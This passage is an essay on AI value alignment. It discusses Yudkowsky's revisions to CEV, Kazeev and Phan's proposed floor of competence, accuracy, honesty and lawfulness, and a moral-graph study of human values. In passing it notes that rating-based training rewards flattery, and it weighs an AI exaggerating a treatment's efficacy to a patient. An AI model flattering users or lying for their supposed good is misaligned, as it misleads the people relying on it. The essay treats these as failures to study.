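Yudkowsky called his 2004 text on CEV "already obsolete" because he was correcting one confusion in it. He had mixed up a procedure for the AI to start with and a description of a good world to live in. After the correction, CEV was only the starting procedure, used to find out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, another kind of AI or nothing at all. He demoted the rules about how much agreement each action needs, because requiring too much compromise at the start could make the programmers' first attempt impossible to replace. People often say instead that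 he abandoned CEV at once. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for example, reports that he considered it obsolete almost immediately after publication.

He kept the central idea for years. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he used CEV to argue against programmers who want to give an AI their own favourite values, such as libertarianism or socialism.

He became more cautious about when anyone should try CEV. According to Arbital, it is far too difficult for a first attempt at building advanced AI, so a project should start with a system that performs a limited task. The project could agree in advance to attempt CEV later. In his 2023 note, he wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw in the bargaining method, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV. He added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence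 to attempt, even with a long time to think.

### The case against copying human preferences

AI developers have to train their systems now, without knowing what humanity would want after reflection. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Because people disagree, some researchers want pluralistic alignment, which represents the range of human values instead of averaging them into one.

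Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", argue that both approaches copy too much. Ratings reward flattery, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, even if the answers are wrong. As for the range of human values, they say much of it is harmful. They cite surveys and reports from many countries, which measure several different things:

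| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that people commonly get jobs through personal connections | A belief about how society works |
| Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable | A value |
| Roughly 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and roughly 30% of adults think physical punishment necessary | A practice, and a belief about what works |
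| Countries in which most people reject homosexuality have well over two billion adults | A value, though the total includes those who don't share it |
| Well-being among people under 25 has fallen over two decades in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand | An outcome |

Some of this evidence is about values, but much of it shows people living in ways they might not choose. The paper itself describes tolerance of bribes and favours as a rational response to corrupt institutions. Someone who pays a bribe to get a hospital bed may wish that nobody had to. In the figures on children, violent discipline also seems to be much more common than the belief that children need it. This evidence supports the paper's claim that an AI shouldn't learn values by copying behaviour, but it doesn't show that people's terminal values are bad.

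Kazeev and Phan think that an AI trained on such behaviour would help to preserve it. If everyone expects jobs to go to relatives, an applicant who relies on merit will probably fail, which confirms the expectation. An AI strengthens this cycle if it gives fluent advice on using connections and works against it if it refuses, though Kazeev and Phan admit that corrupt officials would still have other tools.

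### A floor of four requirements

They propose that every AI should meet a fixed minimum, which they call a floor, whatever its users prefer. The floor has four parts: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the objective, and it means actually solving the user's problem, not just pleasing the user. The other three limit how the AI may do this.

The difference between an objective and a limit matters when a lie would help. Suppose a patient asks an AI about a treatment that works only if she keeps taking it:

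| Answer | Benefit to her health | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates how well the treatment works, so that she keeps taking it | 9 | No |
| Gives the true odds and explains why it is worth continuing | 7 | Yes |
| Declines to answer | 0 | Yes |

If dishonesty only lowered an answer's score by one point, the exaggeration would score 8 and the second answer 7. Because honesty is a limit, the AI can't choose the exaggeration, so it gives the second answer. It declines only if every useful answer breaks a limit.

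Kazeev and Phan relax the floor in some cases. They would let an AI write a persuasive sales pitch, because customers would abandon an assistant that lectured them, but not invent a testimonial. If a law requires an AI to omit something, as Europe's "right to be forgotten" can, the developer should comply as narrowly as possible and disclose that it has done so. If a government requires false statements, developers must obey or leave the market, and no answer satisfies the floor.

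Above the floor, they want AI systems to adapt to their users. For example, career advice can put family first for one person and independence for another. They place a disagreement in this flexible area if no external benchmark makes one side correct and neither side requires the AI to go below the floor.

### Whether the floor is really external

Kazeev and Phan claim that each part of the floor has an external referent, something other than people's approval to check it against. Accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results. Researchers can check honesty by comparing the confidence an AI expresses with the probabilities inside the model. They define lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and impartially, whatever the rules are. By contrast, they say that views about gender roles have no such referent, so an AI could only add up people's opinions.

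An external referent makes an AI's answers easier to check. A model that flatters its users can satisfy every rater and still fail a test of accuracy. But an external referent only lets us check whether an AI has hit a target, not whether the target was worth choosing. The number of paperclips in the world also has an external referent, since anyone can count them and the count doesn't depend on popular opinion or culture, but nobody would include paperclips in the external floor.

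Kazeev and Phan say they chose their targets because the floor puts into practice what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, and they call it an anchor to the most universal human values. The standard behind the floor is therefore human, although many of the checks are not. In the terms of the four-step argument, whether an answer is accurate doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, but accuracy has authority over the AI because of what people care about on reflection.

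Competence is judged by results, and which results count is also a choice. An educational plan might be good for earnings, for independence or for civic life, and the paper lets the user decide which matters. An AI in Jamaica in 1780 could have given a slave-owning planter competent, accurate, honest and lawful help with growing more sugar. Kazeev and Phan might object that slavery gave the planter arbitrary power over other people, which their account of lawfulness opposes. But that objection needs an explanation of why a planter's power over a slave is arbitrary and a farmer's power over a pig is not, and the floor doesn't provide one.

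The floor also doesn't clearly exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to exclude. They say that its commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. An AI committed to accuracy can't call same-sex attraction an illness or claim that beating children helps them. However, someone can believe that wives should obey their husbands without making any false factual claim or breaking any law. If views about gender roles have no external referent, then by the paper's own rule an AI should adapt to disagreement about that belief. To exclude it, the floor would need a further requirement, such as equal concern for everyone affected, and that requirement can't be checked against anything outside human values.

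### Their replies on culture and on CEV

One objection is that the floor's properties, such as accuracy and honesty, reflect the outlook of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but they say the targets differ in an important way, because surveying a different population would change the result for gender roles but not for the vaccination rate. They add that AI developers already train for these properties. The first point is sound, but it shows only that some targets are more stable than others. Stability doesn't justify a target, since the paperclip count is stable too. The second point appeals to what a particular community has accepted, so it is open to the same objection.

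They reject CEV partly because nobody can calculate it, whereas researchers can test accuracy today. They also think CEV already relies on part of the floor, since working out what people would want if they knew more takes accuracy and competence. But they don't want even extrapolated wishes to override the floor. If idealised humans approved of kind lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell them, although the floor forbids it.

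This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the floor expresses what people aspire to on reflection. If reflection led people to approve of some lies told out of kindness, a floor that forbade those lies would no longer express their aspirations and would need another source of authority. Kazeev and Phan offer one when they argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help to achieve almost any set of goals. They call this an objectivity of means and not of ends.

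That gives Caligula good reason to want accurate information and competent advice too. It also makes honesty valuable only as a means, which makes it hard to explain why an AI should be honest when a lie works better. The best defence is probably that an AI can't reliably recognise those cases. Suppose nine kind lies in ten each do 2 points of good and the tenth, when the patient finds out, does 30 points of harm. The average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2, so a firm rule against lying does better than judging each case. This is a good argument for the rule, but it relies on measuring good and harm by what people care about, and it would fail if the AI became good enough at telling the cases apart.

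### Asking people which value is wiser

Kazeev and Phan's evidence concerns what people do more than what they aspire to. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to ask people about their aspirations more directly. A chatbot interviewed each participant about how an AI should respond to a difficult request and turned their answers into a short description of a value. Participants then considered someone who had moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each judgement contributes to an arrow between two values, and the arrows form what the researchers call a moral graph. The values that people most often judge wiser rank highest.

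The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked among the highest, although nobody had told participants whose views to trust.

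This improves on the stalemate between V and V′, in which people on each side preferred their own value. If people who start with V judge that moving to V′ would make someone wiser, they have themselves ranked V below V′, without needing an AI to predict what an ideal version of them would say.

The results are also modest. Three requests can't show how the method would handle other moral questions, and people can find a process fair even if it leads to a bad answer. The chatbot's wording may have affected which values looked attractive. Above all, participants had to use the values they already had to decide what counts as wiser, so five hundred Knobheads could take part, agree that the process was fair, and still draw their arrows towards killing the knobless.
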